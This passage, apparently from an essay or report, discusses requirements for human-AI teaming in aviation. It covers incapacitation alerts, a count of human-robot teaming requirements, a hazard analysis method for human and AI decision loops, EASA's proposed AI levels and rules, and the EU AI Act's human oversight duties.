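*If the pilot flying stops responding during the cruise, the system shall alert the other pilot within 90 seconds in at least 95% of simulator trials, and shall give no more than one false alert per 1,000 flight hours.*

The 90 seconds is the average time co-pilots took to notice an unresponsive pilot in the 1971 simulation, and the other numbers are invented. Without the limit on false alerts, a system that sounded all the time would meet the requirement, because it would never miss an unresponsive pilot.

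To test this, an instructor could secretly ask the pilot flying to stop responding at a random moment. If the system alerts in time in all of 59 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it would do so at least 95% of the time. One failure raises the number of trials needed to 93. Checking the limit on false alerts takes much longer, about 3,000 flight hours with no false alerts. A pass would cover only the kinds of incapacitation that people can act out.

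A requirement for the person's check on the machine could come from Flight 006:

*When the autopilot has less than a quarter of its control-wheel travel left, it shall alert the crew within one second, and at least 95% of pilots shall be able to state within five seconds which way the aircraft will roll if they disconnect it.*

An engineer can check on a test bench whether a system displays its state, but checking whether the crew understands the display requires tests with pilots. Those tests are worth the trouble, because the A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 would have met a requirement that the stabiliser's position merely appear somewhere in the cockpit.

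### Counting the requirements that exist

Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester collected requirements for teams of people and robots from standards, regulations and research papers. They started with 72 candidate sources, read 42 in full and kept 14. Two researchers independently picked out the requirements, agreeing 87% of the time at first, and settled on 361. They kept only those about working together, such as sharing responsibility, and sorted them into 21 categories, 14 of them adapted from a NASA standard. To test the categories, they then collected 448 more requirements from 19 other sources.

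| What the requirement concerns | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the system's status to the person | 35 | 40 |
| Conveying the person's status to the system | 5 | 14 |
| Monitoring the person's performance | 9 | 15 |

"Status" is broad here. The paper's example requirement for the person's side is that users must be able to tell the system their informal priorities, which are closer to intent than to health or attention.

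The imbalance remains when we add the categories for stored data, mode changes, explanations and the limits of decision aids. The first collection then has 77 requirements for informing people about the machine and 14 for informing the machine about people. The second has 79 and 29, and none of its 61 requirements for emergency response covers the person's status or performance.

These counts are decent evidence that a designer who works from existing documents will find much more to copy about displays than about understanding the operator, but poor evidence of how well actual machines understand people. A count gives a one-line aspiration the same weight as a detailed test, and an idea that a standard splits into six clauses is counted six times. The sources were in English and mostly Western, and the second collection drew heavily on one conference.

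The counts also depend on how the researchers defined the categories. The first collection has nine requirements on monitoring human performance and none on monitoring the robot's, but its requirements on system status already cover much of what people would need to monitor the robot. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that machines check people more than people check machines.

Mavridou and colleagues also describe two topics as consistently under-represented: recovery from failure, and overriding the robot or shutting it down. The second collection has only one requirement on recovery and four on override or shutdown. But the first collection has 11 on each topic, so their description seems too strong.

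### Finding hazards where two decision loops meet

Requirements can cover only failures that somebody has thought of. *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a regulatory notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, therefore recommends combining performance requirements with hazard analysis to show that a system behaves as intended. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for failures between people and AI during system design.

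Their method treats the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, makes sense of what it observes, decides and acts. It has five steps:

1. Draw both loops side by side, with every activity in order.
2. Mark each point where an action by one becomes an observation for the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Rewrite the failures in terms of the particular system.
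5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. The first is about the machine's output: whether it is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a tiny change in the input can change the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and whether it still works at the limits of the conditions it was built for. The second is about whether people use the output as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it.

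The paper's example is a fictional airport where AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. The inspiration was a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to put it in the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

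One of the points where the loops meet is the moment when she looks at the recommendation. Larwood and colleagues list three ways it could fail there: the recommended sequence may keep changing, it may be incomprehensible, or it may take too long to understand. They then trace the incomprehensible one:

| Direction | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Back to causes | The situation is at the edge of what the software was built for, or small changes in the data keep reshuffling the sequence |
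| Forward to the immediate effect | The controller loses time, which cancels the benefit of having the software |
| Forward to later effects | After several such cases she ignores the software, or she accepts its advice without understanding it |

The last row is the most useful, because one fault can lead to two opposite habits. Training controllers to trust the software would reduce the first habit but make the second worse. Fixing the cause avoids this problem, for instance by having the software keep its current sequence unless a new one would save at least two minutes. Engineers could then test a requirement that the recommendation change no more than once in the 30 seconds after an emergency call, unless the old recommendation had become unsafe. (Both numbers are invented.) Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for controllers who accept or reject advice in unusual patterns,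 and warning the controller when the software nears its design limits, though they note that this can be hard to detect.

The method doesn't estimate how likely any failure is, and the paper doesn't test whether analysts who use it find more hazards than analysts who don't. Both sets of questions cover only the information the machine gives the person and what she does with it. Suppose the controller has already told the pilot by radio to land next. If the software has no access to the radio, it will go on improving a schedule that she has abandoned. To find this hazard, an analyst would need another set of questions about what the machine has observed of the person. The method allows further sets to be added, and Larwood and colleagues encourage others to develop them.

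### What Europe's aviation regulator has proposed

EASA sorts aviation AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user |
| 1 | Helps a person who makes the decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
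| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention as it happens |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover Levels 1 and 2 and deal with human factors, ethics and AI assurance, meaning evidence that the system does its job safely in the conditions its maker has declared. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, published by Unmanned Airspace, says that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not responded to them in September. The proposed rules were not binding at that point.

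According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), a concept paper released in June 2026 extends the framework to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. But the paper is guidance on possible future rules, and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains how the paper divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach her own goal. In collaboration, which EASA also calls human-AI teaming, the person and the AI share a goal and situation awareness, and communicate with each other. The autopilots at Nagoya would not meet this demanding definition of collaboration.

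The concept paper also distinguishes operational explanations, which give users the right amount of detail when they need it, from development explanations, which give engineers and investigators a deeper technical account. On Flight 006, the captain needed to know that the autopilot was running out of control authority, and the investigators needed the recorded control wheel positions.

For Level 3, the paper describes two kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts her. This works only if the system detects the problem and alerts her early enough. Uber's test car detected the coming collision, but its alert came too late. In delegated oversight, a separate program replaces the human overseer. Like any second monitor, it would add little if it failed in the same circumstances as the AI it oversees.

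### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main requirements concern "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover each system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous.

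Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Much of this resembles Billings's principles, but the article sets no time limits or pass marks. For example, it requires a way to stop the system but does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to recognise the need to stop it. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against assuming that human operators will always detect and deal with anomalies.

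These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some systems for managing critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the Act will affect aircraft mostly through Article 108, which amends EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components have to take the Act's requirements into account. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to AI in aircraft that aviation law already covers. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to Article 108. Cars are in a similar position. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a system like the Patriot.

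### Whether the rules cover the machine's view of the person

Most of these duties are about helping people understand machines. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, describe the AI Act as focusing on transparency, explainability and people's ability to understand and control AI. A system could satisfy Article 14's design duties without being able to tell whether its overseer was awake. (The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers.)

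The Act limits what a machine may infer about people by banning emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under its preamble, detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents does not count as emotion recognition. The ban therefore does not cover fatigue monitors in cockpits, though the Act does not require them.

EASA's approach is more balanced in principle, because an AI must know something about a crew to share situation awareness with it. The previous version of the concept paper gives the example of a virtual co-pilot that monitors the pilot's mental and physical state and workload (AIN, 2024). But the questions EASA suggested to other regulators in 2026 cover alerts, explanations, override, training and whether the human role is realistic, not what the system needs to know about the person. The clearest existing requirement of that kind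 is the EU's rule for driver distraction warnings, which sets a condition and a time limit but applies only to where the driver is looking.

Neglect is only part of the reason for the imbalance. The person is usually responsible for the outcome, so she has the stronger claim to information, and monitoring her raises privacy problems that monitoring a machine does not. Monitoring people is also difficult. The five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed all considered it essential to monitor human performance, but thought it much harder to assess what someone understands or intends than what they physically do.

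Intent may be the best place to start, because a crew can often state it. A requirement might be:

*When the crew decides to land, go around or divert, the system's recorded goal shall match the crew's within five seconds in at least 95% of simulator trials. Otherwise, the system shall show that it does not know the crew's goal.*

Researchers could test this with Endsley's pausing technique, comparing the pilots' answers with the system's log. They would also need to count how often the system indicated that information was unknown, because a system that always did so would pass the test.
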